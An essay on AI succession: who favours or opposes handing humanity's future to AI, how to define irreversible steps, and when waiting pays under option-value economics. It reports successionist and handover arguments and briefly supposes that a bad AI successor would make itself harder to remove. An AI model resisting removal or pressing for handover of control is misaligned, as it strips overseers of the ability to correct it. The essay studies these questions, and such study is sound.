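# Reversible and irreversible steps toward AI succession

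## What a moratorium on AI succession would have to forbid

AI succession means that artificial intelligence (AI) systems replace humans in deciding the course of the future, whether or not humans go extinct. In *The Age of Robots*, the roboticist Hans Moravec (1993) expected robots to reason like humans within about fifty years, and wrote that humanity would by then have produced "a worthy successor" or turned itself into something quite new. By autumn 2026, the heads of AI companies were arguing about AI succession in public, because many insiders had come to expect superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) soon.

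Some people want AI succession, many more are appalled by it, and others would rather not decide yet. This last group needs a succession moratorium, a rule that defers any step committing humanity to AI succession until a stated condition is met. Anyone drafting such a rule has to specify the condition that ends it and the steps it forbids. Listing those steps requires knowing which steps toward succession people could later reverse.

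### What the word covers

In its most extreme sense, succession means that humans go extinct and AI inherits the world. *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading* (Torres, 2026) quotes the journalist Sigal Samuel, who defines AI successionists as people who regard AI as humanity's rightful heir and would hand it the world even if humans died out as a result.

Humans might also survive but no longer decide anything that shapes what happens next. The Futurist (1999), reviewing a later book by Moravec, described a long and idyllic retirement in which robots supply wealth and health, and people end up in roughly the position of pets or animals in a nature preserve.

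People could also hand over control voluntarily. Teslo (2026) reports in *Handing over humanity* that people in San Francisco call this "handoverism", in which humanity survives but entrusts the direction of its future to AI. In the version that the blogger Scott Alexander prefers, as Teslo reads him, people first satisfy themselves that a godlike AI is fully aligned (roughly, that it has the aims they would want it to have) and then ask it to arrange the world as it sees fit.

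Extinction and survival are outcomes, while a voluntary transfer of control is a route that could lead to either. Humans could also survive without control even if nobody had agreed to give it up. A moratorium can forbid only acts, such as signing a treaty or launching a product. To forbid an outcome, it must forbid the acts that lead to it, which requires someone to know in advance what those acts are.

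A drafter would also have to decide whether a person whose mind has been uploaded to a computer counts as a human or as an AI system, because the definition of succession does not settle this. Torres complains that the word obscures a second group, who reject AI successors but want humans to become posthuman, for instance by uploading their minds. Members of this group may say that ordinary humans could live alongside the new kind, but Torres finds that implausible and expects ordinary humans to die out either way.

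### Who welcomes succession and who opposes it

Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning (training a system by trial and reward), argued in a 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel that succession to AI, or to humans augmented by it, is inevitable. He gave four reasons: no government or organisation gives humanity a single view of how to run the world; researchers will eventually figure out how intelligence works; they won't stop at the human level; and the most intelligent things will gain resources and power over time.

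That is a forecast, and accepting it does not require welcoming the outcome. Patel accepted all four steps and stayed worried. Sutton welcomes succession for other reasons. He sees a great transition in the history of the universe, from things that replicate without understanding themselves to things that minds design. He thinks humanity's record is poor enough to make change attractive, and he says people can choose whether to regard AIs as their offspring. He also wants any change to be voluntary, though he does not say whose consent would count. Patel answered that the Bolshevik Revolution was change too, and that he would want to know what kind of change was on offer before agreeing to it. If Sutton is right that nobody can speak for humanity, then nobody could impose a moratorium on its behalf either.

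In *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, the AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit quotes Moravec calling future machines "mind children". The entrepreneur Daniel Faggella is more selective and argues for building a "worthy successor". In his interview series The Trajectory, he asks which posthuman intelligences "deserve to steer the future beyond humanity". An invitation-only symposium has been held on the idea. According to Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026), the former congressman Brad Carson defended the view there that AI is just a tool. *Would the Singularity Foment War?* (Torres, 2026) reproduces an October 2026 post in which Elon Musk called the spread of superintelligence to the stars a great success for a "biological bootloader". A bootloader is a small program that starts a larger one, and many readers took Musk to mean the human species.

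Support for AI succession depends on the kind of succession. The computer scientist Jaron Lanier, quoted in Futurism's *Apocalypse Now, Hopefully*, says that few people believe humans should get out of AI's way, but that those few hold very influential positions. The milder view, in which humans survive and hand over control, has a larger following. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, cites Teslo's estimate that 30–40% of the AI safety community supports it, and adds that the general public intensely dislikes it.

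Even opponents of AI succession leave room for it under some conditions. Kulveit calls successionist ideologies false and dangerous. He argues that because most humans want their children to inherit the future, the main ways to bring succession about are force and trickery. Yet he allows that a much wiser humanity might someday choose some handover after reflection. The essay *Why I am not a successionist* rejects being "better" than our descendants as a reason to pick an AI successor, but grants that building a worthy one makes sense if human extinction is nearly certain anyway. Alexander, in *Should The Future Be Human?* (2024), said he would be most willing to accept replacement by AIs that did not want to replace us by force. These writers object mainly to what kind of succession is proposed, when, and by whom, so a moratorium suits their views better than a permanent ban.

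The dispute reached the newspapers in November 2026, when Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported that some employees of Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, believe humanity will and in many cases should hand authority to superintelligent systems. Alexandr Wang of Meta and Sam Altman of OpenAI had spoken publicly against any such handover. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied the same day that it was absurd to attribute the view to him. Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, notes that his stated position closely resembles Altman's. Nobody in the exchange defended anything they called a surrender of human control, so the open question between the companies is where ordinary automation ends and surrender begins.

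### The long reflection

While it waits, humanity might undertake what the philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill call the long reflection, a proposed period of secure, unhurried deliberation about what future to aim for before any lasting commitment. Ord described it in his book *The Precipice* and added some details in a discussion beneath *The Long (Self-)Correction*, a post by Wei Dai, who writes on AI safety and philosophy.

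In Ord's account, humanity first deals with current dangers and builds good defences against new ones, and only then reflects. He pictures this as the messy process of philosophy, politics, civil society and religion that he credits with large moral improvements over the past three thousand years, not as a formal body with a timetable. He wants that process to continue uninterrupted, ideally for thousands of years. His upper bound is millions of years, after which humanity would start to lose an appreciable share of the future by delaying.

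Ord meant the reflection to happen before anyone builds superintelligence, and he thinks MacAskill did too. In his view, humanity does not have to take the risk of building superintelligence to get help with the thinking, because narrower and safer tools, such as Wikipedia and theorem provers, could help instead. The reflection would delay only radical technologies and choices, such as superintelligence or the spread of humanity through the galaxy. Even those could go ahead once people had become sure that the risk was low, found a low-risk version, or established that the risk was unavoidable. Ord therefore rejects as a common caricature the idea, which he attributes to the economist Robin Hanson among others, that the reflection would ban every new technology until it was over.

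Dai doubts that time to think is enough. He asks of an ordinary pause in AI development, "Pause until when, and for what purpose?", and answers that humans are at present too flawed to build powerful AI at all. He thinks they are bad at philosophy and long-range strategy, do not notice this, and are easy to manipulate. In his view, people would have to use the pause to repair those faults, with no guarantee of success. Ord replied that he sees the two proposals as parts of the same thing, but they could lead to quite different moratoriums. A moratorium that ends when engineers can show that a system is safe might last only years, while one that ends when human judgement has become trustworthy might last for centuries, and it is hard to say who would certify that it had.

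The case for deferring succession in particular is that humanity does not know whether a successor would be any good, and that a mistake might be permanent. On the first point, Alexander notes that the AIs might not be conscious, might form something nearer to a hive mind than a society of individuals, and might have no art or music if those grew out of peculiarities of the human brain. Kulveit makes both points when he warns that replacing humanity could destroy things nobody yet understands, possibly forever.

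The case for a moratorium depends on two claims, that people don't know whether a particular successor would be good and that they couldn't reverse a handover. If they knew the successor would be good, permanence would be no objection to it. If they could reverse a handover, their ignorance would be a reason to test one on a small scale. Because the proposal depends so heavily on irreversibility, the drafter of a moratorium has to define "irreversible" clearly.

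### Too wide or too late

A moratorium could forbid everything that might lead to succession, but that rule would be very broad. Castro reports that Amodei, in his reply, distinguished letting AI govern society from letting an AI system complete a particular task from beginning to end, such as driving a car, designing a cancer drug or writing software. Most people would call these tasks ordinary automation, but each of them moves decisions from humans to machines. Mills reports that proponents of handing over authority use self-driving cars as their model. They argue that once statistics show the machine is the safer driver, the logical course is for humans to drive far less, and they would extend the same reasoning to larger matters. A ban broad enough to block the first step of this argument would have to forbid self-driving taxis. If Sutton's four steps are right, it would also have to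 forbid basic research into how intelligence works.

The opposite approach is to forbid only the final transfer, meaning the treaty, statute or instruction by which humans formally give an AI system authority over their future. That rule would leave taxis and drug design alone, but it might never apply to anything. Castro quotes the historian Yuval Noah Harari, whose biggest fear is that within five to twenty years humans will no longer understand finance, politics or science, because the systems that run the world will have grown beyond them. In that future, there might be no formal transfer to forbid, or the transfer might only ratify a dependence that people can no longer escape.

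Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, gives a further reason to think that the last moment is too late for a moratorium to apply. He knows of only one plan that avoids handover and is not at least as doomed, which is to not build superintelligent AI. If he is right, the real choice is whether to build it, and that comes well before anyone drafts an instrument of transfer. But a moratorium on building it would give up a great deal for nothing if he is wrong.

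A rule between the two would forbid the steps people could not reverse and permit the rest. Any such rule will misclassify some steps, either forbidding reversible ones or permitting irreversible ones.

A moratorium can mistakenly forbid a step that people could have undone. Suppose it bars AI systems from designing drugs on their own, and legislators later learn that human chemists could have resumed the work within a year. Legislators can then lift the ban, but patients will have missed whatever benefits the drugs would have brought in the meantime, and those who died waiting can't be helped.

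A moratorium can also permit a step that people could not undo. Suppose it allows the release of a self-copying system because the operators mistakenly believe they can recall it. Amending the moratorium afterwards would not remove the copies already in circulation.

A stricter moratorium would allow fewer irreversible steps but forbid more reversible ones, and a looser one would do the opposite. Reducing both kinds of error requires better knowledge of which steps people can in fact reverse, and how dramatic a step looks is a poor guide to that. A parliament that gave an AI system a binding vote for one year would make headlines around the world, yet the power might lapse on schedule with no harm done. If a ministry quietly stopped training staff to do a job that an AI system had taken over, it might have nobody able to take the work back ten years later.

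Five kinds of step are the main candidates for the forbidden list:

- Governments and firms could delegate economic and political decisions to AI systems until the humans who formally approve those decisions have no practical way to make them differently.
- Developers could build AI systems that copy themselves, or publish a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained system), after which nobody may be able to recall every copy.
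- Societies could let human skills and the infrastructure behind them decay, so that people who wanted the work back could no longer do it.
- AI systems could change what people value, until those who might have reversed the change no longer wish to.
- Developers could create AI systems with moral or legal claims of their own, so that switching them off or taking back their powers would wrong someone.

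## What it means for a step to be irreversible

A moratorium that forbids only irreversible steps needs a definition of "irreversible" that its drafters can apply to the five candidates. Everyday usage is too inconsistent to provide one, since people call stirring milk into coffee, a patient's death and the building of a dam irreversible but mean something different each time.

### Physics, medicine and economics

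Manson (2007), in *The Concept of Irreversibility*, distinguished thermodynamic, medical and economic senses of the word. For each sense, he identified what it applies to and whether it is purely descriptive or also evaluative.

In thermodynamics, milk stirred into coffee is an example of an irreversible process. Stirring raises the total entropy (roughly, disorder) of the coffee and its surroundings, and that total cannot fall under the second law of thermodynamics, so the milk does not separate out again. Uffink's *Three Concepts of Irreversibility and Three Versions of the Second Law* names Max Planck as the chief proponent of the view that the law expresses the irreversibility of all natural processes. In this sense, switching an AI system on and switching it off again are both irreversible, so the thermodynamic sense cannot be used to tell reversible steps from irreversible ones. *Two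 Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* (Sunstein 2008) notes that any loss is in a sense irreversible because time is linear, but that sense has the same problem.

In medicine, "irreversible" applies to lost functions of a living body, and it implies a judgement that the healthy state is worth getting back. Cole argued in *The reversibility of death* that the word is ambiguous in definitions of death based on irreversible loss of brain function. It could mean that the doctors present cannot restore the function, or that nobody ever could by any means. The first claim is much easier to be sure of, and Cole objected that recent definitions rely on that certainty while drawing moral conclusions that require the second. A drafter could make the same mistake by showing that nobody can take a power back from an AI system today and concluding that nobody will ever be able to.

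The economic sense applies to decisions and investments. A government can demolish a dam, but it cannot recover the construction costs and must also pay for the demolition. Irreversibility in this sense comes in degrees and depends on who is paying. Most steps toward succession will have costs of this kind, so the economic sense is the best starting point for a moratorium, but it has to be combined with the medical idea of a particular condition that people want restored.

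### How environmental scientists use the word

Environmental scientists have used the word "irreversible" for decades in warnings that governments act on. In *The concepts of irreversibility and reversibility in research on anthropogenic environmental changes*, Buhr, Lenzi and colleagues (2025) examined how carefully researchers use the concept. They searched three databases in 2023 and found 14,705 unique records. They screened titles and abstracts with the help of machine-learning software, going through about a third of the records by hand, and then assessed 996 articles in full. The concept played a key role in the argument, rationale or results of only 91 articles. Of these, 74.7% did not define it, although more than half used it as a main criterion of analysis.

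The definitions of irreversibility that Buhr and colleagues found disagree with one another. Some articles use the word categorically, for an end from which no return is possible, such as extinction. Others use it relatively, for a change that will not reverse on the scales of time or space that concern people. A glacier that would grow back in ten thousand years is irreversibly lost only in the relative sense. Buhr and colleagues acknowledge that specialists in one field may share an unstated definition. They also searched only for words built on "revers-", so they may have missed careful work on "recoverability".

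The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) changed its definition of "irreversible" between its fifth and sixth assessment reports. In the fifth, a state was irreversible if natural recovery would take substantially longer than the original change had taken. In the sixth, it is irreversible if recovery would take substantially longer than "the time scale of interest". Suppose loggers clear a forest in a month and it needs eighty years to regrow. Taken literally, the older definition makes the loss irreversible, while the newer one makes it reversible for anyone planning over a thousand years.

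Both IPCC definitions count only recovery through natural processes. One climate study in the review instead counted recovery that people bring about by removing carbon dioxide from the air. It treated an aspect of the climate as restored if its average returned to the range of normal variation. These scientists had to decide who or what does the restoring, how long it may take, and how close to the original state is close enough. Anyone drafting a succession moratorium has to decide the same things.

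### A definition with its terms filled in

Pols and Romijn (2013), in *Irreversible Social Change*, argue that a change is irreversible only relative to some party, which may be one person or all of humanity. On their definition, the party can expect the effects to last its lifetime or longer and cannot acquire the means to undo them. The change must also destroy something the party has reason to think irreplaceable, or create something without a functional equivalent. Their example is the Tanzanian government's 99-year leases of land to foreign investors. A smallholder who farmed the land will not live to see such a lease end, though the country can outlast it.

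For a moratorium, a step can be defined as irreversible if a named actor cannot afterward restore the earlier state, in the respects that matter, within a stated time and at a stated cost. For AI, the definition also has to specify whether the people restoring that state may rely on the AI system whose powers they are taking away.

Suppose a grid operator lets an AI system decide which power stations run, and closes its control room. With the system's help, the operator could train a new human staff in two years for £400 million. Without it, training would take five years. Many small batteries have since been added to the grid and made it harder to run, so the new staff would have more blackouts than the old staff did. The table keeps these facts fixed and changes one term at a time.

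| Term changed | What would count as reversal | Class of the step |
|---|---|---|
| None | The operator puts humans back in charge within three years, for at most £500 million, with the AI system's help | Reversible |
| Features | As in the first row, and blackouts are as rare as they were before the handover | Irreversible |
| Actor | A town on the grid, which cannot give the operator orders, puts humans back in charge | Irreversible |
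| Time | The operator has one year | Irreversible |
| Cost | The operator has £200 million | Irreversible |
| AI help | The operator has three years but must do without the AI system | Irreversible |

A moratorium has to fix the terms beforehand, because anyone who can choose them after seeing the facts can get whichever answer they like. Choosing them is partly a political matter. Two climate studies in the review by Buhr and colleagues distinguish a political time horizon of less than a century from an ethical one of 1,000 or 10,000 years. If 10,000 years are allowed for reversal, very little that leaves humans alive and free to act would count as irreversible. A more useful limit is the time until something else makes reversal impossible, such as the retirement of the last people who know how to do the job.

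The case for a single answer is stronger on whether taking a decision back can depend on the AI system's help. People should be able to do it without that help, because they will most want a decision back when they have stopped trusting the system that makes it. A plan that needs that system's cooperation is then of very little use. Help from a different AI system might be acceptable if it does not share the first one's faults.

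The definition must also depend on what the named actor can do in practice. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) point out in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that an organisation may keep legal authority over an AI system and physical access to it, but still find it hard to intervene because it has no workable alternative. A statute that gives a minister the right to withdraw a delegation at any time doesn't show that the minister could exercise that right.

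### Hysteresis

Undoing a step is often much harder than taking it, and one reason is hysteresis. A system with hysteresis does not go back the way it came, so removing the cause of a change does not undo the change.

Suppose a lake turns murky when phosphorus from the surrounding farms rises above 60 units, but clears only when phosphorus falls below 20. At 40 units, the lake may be clear or murky, depending on its history. If farmers let phosphorus rise to 61 and then cut it to 59, they have removed the cause, but the water will stay murky until phosphorus falls below 20.

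If the lower threshold were 5 units, clearing the lake might mean closing most of the farms. If it were below zero, no cut in phosphorus would be enough, and the change would be irreversible for anyone who could act only on phosphorus. One typology in the review treats irreversible change this way, as a stronger form of hysteresis. Usage is loose here too. One author in the review calls a change irreversible when reversing it only takes a bigger push than causing it did. Others use "irreversible" in the same sense and call changes with no way back "permanently irreversible".

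Delegation to AI could show hysteresis, as the lake does. A ministry might hand over a job when an AI system becomes slightly better at it than the staff, yet keep the system after it becomes slightly worse, because rebuilding the department would cost more than tolerating the errors. A ministry that promises to take the job back if performance drops is assuming that there is no hysteresis.

### Reachability

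Researchers in reinforcement learning have defined irreversibility precisely. An agent (here, a program that chooses actions) moves a simulated world from one state to another. If an action takes the world from state $s$ to state $s'$, the agent can recover $s$ when some sequence of later actions leads back to it. *REVERSAL-BENCH* (2026) calls a state "absorbing" if no permitted sequence of actions leads from it back to the starting conditions.

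An agent that nobody resets will eventually enter an absorbing state unless it can avoid the danger altogether. With a constant risk of 0.1% per step, its chance of being stuck after 1,000 steps is $1 - 0.999^{1000}$, or about 63%. The same calculation would apply to a long reflection lasting thousands of years, with the risk counted per year instead of per step.

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, wanted agents to finish their tasks without needless damage, such as breaking a vase on the way across a room. They defined the reachability of state $y$ from state $x$ as

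$$R(x;y) = \max_{\pi} \mathbb{E}\,\gamma^{N_\pi(x;y)}$$

Here $\pi$ is a policy (a rule for choosing actions), $N_\pi(x;y)$ is the number of steps that policy takes to get from $x$ to $y$, and $\gamma$ is a discount factor of at most 1. With $\gamma = 1$, the formula gives the highest achievable probability of ever reaching $y$ from $x$. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a state the agent is sure to reach in ten steps scores about 0.90, so slow recoveries count for less than quick ones.

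The definition above includes the words "in the respects that matter" because a rule that demanded the exact earlier state would treat nearly every step as equally bad. Suppose designers discourage irreversible actions in the obvious way, by subtracting from the agent's reward a penalty of $1 - R$, measured on the state they want kept within reach. This penalty reaches its maximum once the agent has broken one vase, so breaking a hundred adds nothing to it. In one test, the agent had to move a box out of its way. It could push the box into a corner, where the box would be stuck for good, or to the side, where the agent could push it back but would end up on the other side of the box. Neither route allowed a return to the exact starting arrangement, so both drew the full penalty and the agent took the shorter one, into the corner.

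Krakovna and colleagues replaced this penalty with relative reachability, the average loss of access to all states:

$$d(s_t; s'_t) = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s \in S}\max\big(R(s'_t;s) - R(s_t;s),\,0\big)$$

Here $s_t$ is the current state, $s'_t$ is a baseline state, and $S$ is the set of all states. The corner makes many more states unreachable than the side does. Agents trained with this penalty took the longer, safer route.

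The choice of baseline also mattered. In another test, a conveyor belt carried a sushi dish towards a hungry customer. When the baseline was the starting state, the agent took the dish off the belt, because a customer eating sushi is also an irreversible change. The agent no longer had that incentive when the baseline was what would have happened if it had done nothing. But in a test that rewarded the agent for rescuing a vase from the belt, this baseline could lead it to collect the reward and then put the vase back to be smashed, since the vase would have broken without the agent. The fix was to compare the world at each step with what would have happened if the agent had skipped only its latest action.

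All these experiments took place in tiny grid worlds, and the exact calculation compares every pair of states, which is infeasible in larger environments. The measure also gives every state equal weight. Krakovna and colleagues suggest learning weights from human feedback, and they discuss a later measure, attainable utility, which uses the ability to achieve a range of goals instead of access to states. *Learning to Undo* (2025) describes a practical method that needs less computation. It records how often an agent returns to a state within a fixed number of steps, so an action that the agent could undo but never does gets the same low score as one that it can't undo.

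### Steps that are irreversible only together

Suppose an AI system runs a water network, and two teams of people could still run it by hand. If one team is gone, the other can train a replacement, but if both are gone, nobody is left to teach the work.

```
              both teams
              ↑↓      ↑↓
        only B          only A
             ↓          ↓
             neither team
```

Removing team A leads to "only B", and team B can then return the world to the state at the top of the diagram. Removing team B is just as easy to undo. No arrow leads out of "neither team", so reaching that state is irreversible.

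Relative reachability quantifies this. With $\gamma = 1$, all four states are reachable from the top state, and also from "only A" and "only B", so removing either team alone scores 0. From "neither team", only that state is reachable, so removing both teams loses three of the four states and scores 0.75.

The second removal is the irreversible one when the removals happen in a known order and whoever makes the second knows about the first. But either removal can come second, and two ministries could each close a team in the same week after checking, correctly, that the other team existed. A list of forbidden acts drawn up by considering each act separately, starting from today's situation, would allow both closures.

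Planning theory, the branch of computer science that deals with sequences of actions, offers a stricter test. In *Cost-Sensitive Reversibility of Non-Deterministic Actions*, Canonaco, Pozanco and Borrajo (2026) use the established notion of universal reversibility, which requires that an action can be undone whatever state it is taken in. Removing team A fails this test, because somebody could do it after team B had already gone. The test would forbid the dangerous pair of removals, but it would also forbid closing one team while the other was working well. A rule that protected the last remaining backup, whichever it was, would allow that closure, but somebody would have to track how many backups remained.

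Backups are hard to count because, as Sienicki and Sienicki observe, safeguards that look separate may fail together if they depend on the same communications, infrastructure or institutions. If both teams relied on maps that only the AI system kept up to date, the network never had more than one backup, and may have had none.

### Inevitable, permanent, catastrophic or expensive

An inevitable change will happen whatever anyone does. Pols and Romijn imagine that the last tigers are about to kill the last antelopes, and that the only way to save the antelopes is to kill the tigers. One species disappears either way, so irreversibility gives no reason to prefer one course to the other. If succession is inevitable, as Sutton believes, its irreversibility is no argument against it, though people could still care about when it comes and what kind of successor they get.

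A permanent change lasts, whether or not anyone could have reversed it. If humans handed over a power and never took it back, though they could have done so in any year, the handover would be permanent but not irreversible. Doctors sometimes use permanence as a proxy for irreversibility. The physician James Bernat, quoted in *"Irreversibility" and the Modern Understanding of Death*, accepts this proxy for loss of circulation because permanent loss "quickly and inevitably becomes irreversible". The proxy would work poorly for succession because a handover might stay reversible for decades while nobody acted. Sienicki and Sienicki add that failure to recover by some date does not establish permanence, which requires explaining why the realistic routes back are closed.

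How bad a change is and whether people can recover from it are also separate questions. A regional war may kill millions and leave recovery possible, and Pols and Romijn count education among the irreversible changes that may be improvements. Sienicki and Sienicki split the probability of a permanent loss, meaning extinction, irrecoverable collapse or lasting human disempowerment, into two parts:

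$$P(\text{loss}) = P(\text{catastrophe}) \times P(\text{loss} \mid \text{catastrophe}) + P(\text{loss without catastrophe})$$

A slow transfer of authority to AI systems belongs in the last term. A moratorium triggered only by disasters would miss it.

The line between irreversible and expensive steps is the hardest of these to draw, because the definition includes a stated cost. *Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) classifies the actions of AI agents and counts one as irreversible if nothing can compensate for it or if compensating would cost too much. It has a separate class for actions that an agent can compensate for but not exactly undo, such as sending an email, which it can follow with a correction. The distinction between compensating and undoing is worth keeping, because a pension for the staff of a closed control room compensates them but does not put humans back in charge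 of the grid.

Canonaco and colleagues treat cost separately by giving every reversal a budget. In their example, a shopping agent wants to undo an order and get the item back into its cart. Every action costs 1 except returning a delivered item, which costs 10. If the item has not shipped, the agent cancels the order, searches for the item again and adds it to the cart, for a total of 3. If it has shipped, the total is 12. These totals are best cases, because the item may sell out before the agent can add it, and the agent may have to repeat the search any number of times. The agent will eventually succeed, provided that each attempt has a real chance, but the total cost has no upper limit.

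They applied their tests to 1,871 actions from standard planning problems. For 383 they could guarantee reversal within a fixed budget, and for another 506 they could guarantee it only with no upper limit on the cost. They proved that 158 were irreversible, and their tests could not settle 813. Of the 506, 504 come from a single problem, so the number may not be typical, but the category matters for succession. A guarantee that a government can eventually take a power back, with no limit on the cost, does not establish that the step is reversible in the sense a moratorium needs.

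## Why it can pay to keep options open

The fact that humanity could not undo a step is not enough reason to forbid it, since people do irreversible things all the time and are often glad they did. In 1974, the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, gave a reason for caution. They studied decisions such as whether to develop a wild area that nobody could later restore, and found that the usual comparison of expected costs and benefits makes such a project look better than it is. The comparison leaves out what planners lose by building now, which is the chance to act on what they learn later. Economists call the value of that chance option value.

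*Quasi-option value*, a chapter in the OECD's guide to cost-benefit analysis, brings together the three premises needed to argue for keeping options open: the planners are uncertain about the payoffs, they can learn more by waiting, and at least one of their choices is irreversible. The case for a succession moratorium already rests on uncertainty and irreversibility, so only the premise about learning is new. If waiting could not reduce the uncertainty, delay would gain nothing. The argument does not require anyone to dislike risk.

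Arrow and Fisher originally claimed only that irreversibility lowers a project's benefits, which planners then weigh against its costs as usual, as Fisher and Hanemann (1985) remind readers in *Quasi-Option Value*. They did not claim that people should avoid every irreversible step.

### A handover in two periods

Suppose that handing the future to an AI successor is worth 10 in each period if the successor is good and −30 if it is bad. A period in which humans stay in charge is worth 0. The chance that the successor is good is 0.8. There are two periods, which count equally, and nobody can undo a handover.

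A handover now has an expected value of 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 = 2 per period, or 4 in total. People who wait get 0 in the first period. If they find out for certain before the second period whether the successor is good, they hand over only to a good one, so waiting has an expected value of 0.8 × 10 = 8. Waiting is therefore better than handing over now, even though handing over now is better than never doing so.

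Waiting may well fail to bring certain knowledge. If such knowledge arrives only with probability $q$, and people otherwise hand over based on the original odds, waiting is worth $8q + 2(1-q) = 2 + 6q$, which exceeds 4 only when $q$ is above 1/3.

The better choice also depends on how likely the successor is to be good. If the chance were 0.9, handing over now would be worth 12 and waiting to find out for certain would be worth only 9, so people should hand over at once, even though they could never take it back. Handing over immediately is the better choice whenever the chance is above 6/7, or about 86%.

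The case for waiting is stronger when the future is longer. With 100 periods instead of two, waiting for one period is worthwhile if the chance of learning the truth in it exceeds 1 in 297, because the delay lasts one period and a mistake would last for the other 99. Much of the appeal of a long reflection comes from this arithmetic, which gives distant periods full weight and assumes that waiting does no irreversible harm.

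In the two-period case, suppose that people can undo a bad handover in the second period at a loss of $c$, where $c$ is below 30. If they are sure to learn the truth by then, acting now is worth $2 + 0.8 \times 10 - 0.2c = 10 - 0.2c$. This beats waiting, which is still worth 8, when $c$ is below 10.

If they learn the truth only with probability $q$, acting early still earns an expected 2 in the first period. It costs them $c$ only if the successor is bad and they find out, which has probability $0.2q$. So acting now wins when

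$$c < \frac{2}{0.2q} = \frac{10}{q}$$

If people have a 50% chance of learning the truth, they should act now as long as reversing the step would lose them less than 20. Being able to go back matters less when they expect to learn less.

In this example, a cost threshold separates reversible steps from irreversible ones. A handover that would cost 9 to undo is permitted and one that would cost 11 is forbidden, though the two may differ little physically. The threshold also depends on what the handover would earn in the meantime and on what people expect to learn, so engineers cannot set it by studying reversal alone. In the example, $c$ is also known in advance, but a successor that turned out to be bad might well raise $c$ by making itself harder to remove.

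### Two option values

Economists use "option value" for two different quantities, and people who confuse them can reach the wrong decision. One, called quasi-option value, comes from Arrow, Fisher and Henry and from later work by Michael Hanemann. The other comes from Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck, who treated investment projects like financial options. Traeger's *What's the Option?* (2013) shows how the two relate in a two-period setting like the one above. This table applies his definitions to the original example, in which nobody can undo a handover and waiting brings certain knowledge.

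| Quantity | What it compares | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Net present value | Handing over now with never handing over | 4 − 0 = 4 |
| Quasi-option value | Waiting and learning with waiting and not learning | 8 − 2 = 6 |
| Simple option value | Waiting and not learning with never handing over | 2 − 0 = 2 |
| Dixit–Pindyck option value | The best choice if people can wait with the best choice if it is now or never | 8 − 4 = 4 |

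Under Traeger's rule, people should add the simple option value to the quasi-option value, and act now only if the net present value is larger than that total. Here the net present value is 4 and the total is 8, so they should wait. The Dixit–Pindyck value leads to the same decision more directly, because people should wait whenever it is positive.

The quasi-option value is never negative, so it doesn't show on its own that waiting is right. When the chance of a good successor is 0.9, for example, the quasi-option value is still 3, but the Dixit–Pindyck value is 0 and people should act at once. Fisher and Hanemann wrote their note to correct another economist who had mistaken the quasi-option value for the whole net benefit of preservation. Arguing that humanity should wait because a handover would destroy option value is a similar mistake.

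The quasi-option value measures how large a correction a planner needs after forgetting about learning. Fisher and Hanemann describe it as a shadow tax on development. In the example, such a planner thinks handing over now is worth 4 and waiting is worth 2. A tax of 6 on the handover turns that advantage of 2 into the correct disadvantage of 4. That 6 is the irreversibility premium, the extra value worth giving up to avoid a step because nobody can undo it.

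Few estimates of these values come from real cases, and they differ on how large the values are. The OECD chapter describes a study of Costa Rican forests in which the quasi-option value justified more conservation but mattered much less than ordinary questions of valuation, such as what the forests were worth to the rest of the world. By contrast, in a survey of 158 people about cleaning up a lake in Iowa, the compensation people wanted for giving up the chance to learn more for a year was over 75% of what they would pay for the cleanup.

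### When better information does not favour caution

Arrow, Fisher and Henry showed that people who expect to learn more should take smaller irreversible steps now if the choice is all-or-nothing or the payoffs are proportional to the size of the step. Economists call this the irreversibility effect. In 1980, Larry Epstein found a more general condition for it.

Let $a$ be the size of the step people take today, $p$ the probabilities they will assign once the news has arrived, and $j(a,p)$ the best expected payoff they can then get. Let $j_a$ be the change in that payoff when $a$ is slightly larger. Better information favours a smaller step today if $j_a$ is concave in $p$ (its graph bends downward) and a larger one if $j_a$ is convex.

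In the handover example, $a$ could be the share of decisions that people hand over in the first period, and $p$ the revised probability that the successor is good. A full handover is then worth $40p - 30$ in the second period. If that is positive, people hand over everything else, and it doesn't matter how much they handed over early. If it is negative, they cannot take back what they handed over, and each unit of it leaves them worse off. So $j_a = \min(40p - 30,\ 0)$, which rises until $p$ reaches 0.75 and is flat after that. This is concave, so the irreversibility effect holds.

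Several economists used conditions of this kind to argue that the irreversibility effect often fails. Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002), in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect*, replied that these conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so the effect can hold even where a condition fails. They accepted two real violations, one of which requires an oddly shaped benefit function, but thought neither very important in practice.

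The other case is a saver who cares more about an even standard of living than about her total wellbeing. If she expects to invest better later, she can afford to save less now, even though savings would keep her options open. A generation with such preferences might leave its descendants fewer options because it expected them to be better informed. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* reports the same failure, but finds that the effect holds whenever information is worth more to people with more flexibility. In the handover example, knowing for certain is worth 6 to people who have handed over nothing and 0 to people who have handed over everything.

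Salanié and Treich (2009) raise a more serious difficulty for a moratorium in *Option Value and Flexibility*. They show that the effect depends on treating irreversibility as a hard barrier, with an infinite cost of going back. When they replaced this barrier with smoothly rising costs in a version of Arrow and Fisher's forest problem, better information could favour cutting either more or fewer trees now, depending on fine details of the cost curve.

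The same thing can happen in the handover example. Suppose undoing a handover loses 8 in value, and a crude test will flag every bad successor but also a quarter of the good ones. The test flags 40% of successors, and half of those are bad. Undoing a flagged handover is still better than keeping it, so acting now is worth 2 + 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 8 = 4.8, while waiting is worth 6. With a perfect test, acting now is worth 8.4 and waiting is worth 8. The better test favours the early handover because false alarms no longer lead people to remove good successors at a loss. Most steps toward succession will be possible to reverse, but only at a loss, so better prospects of learning may not strengthen the case for waiting.

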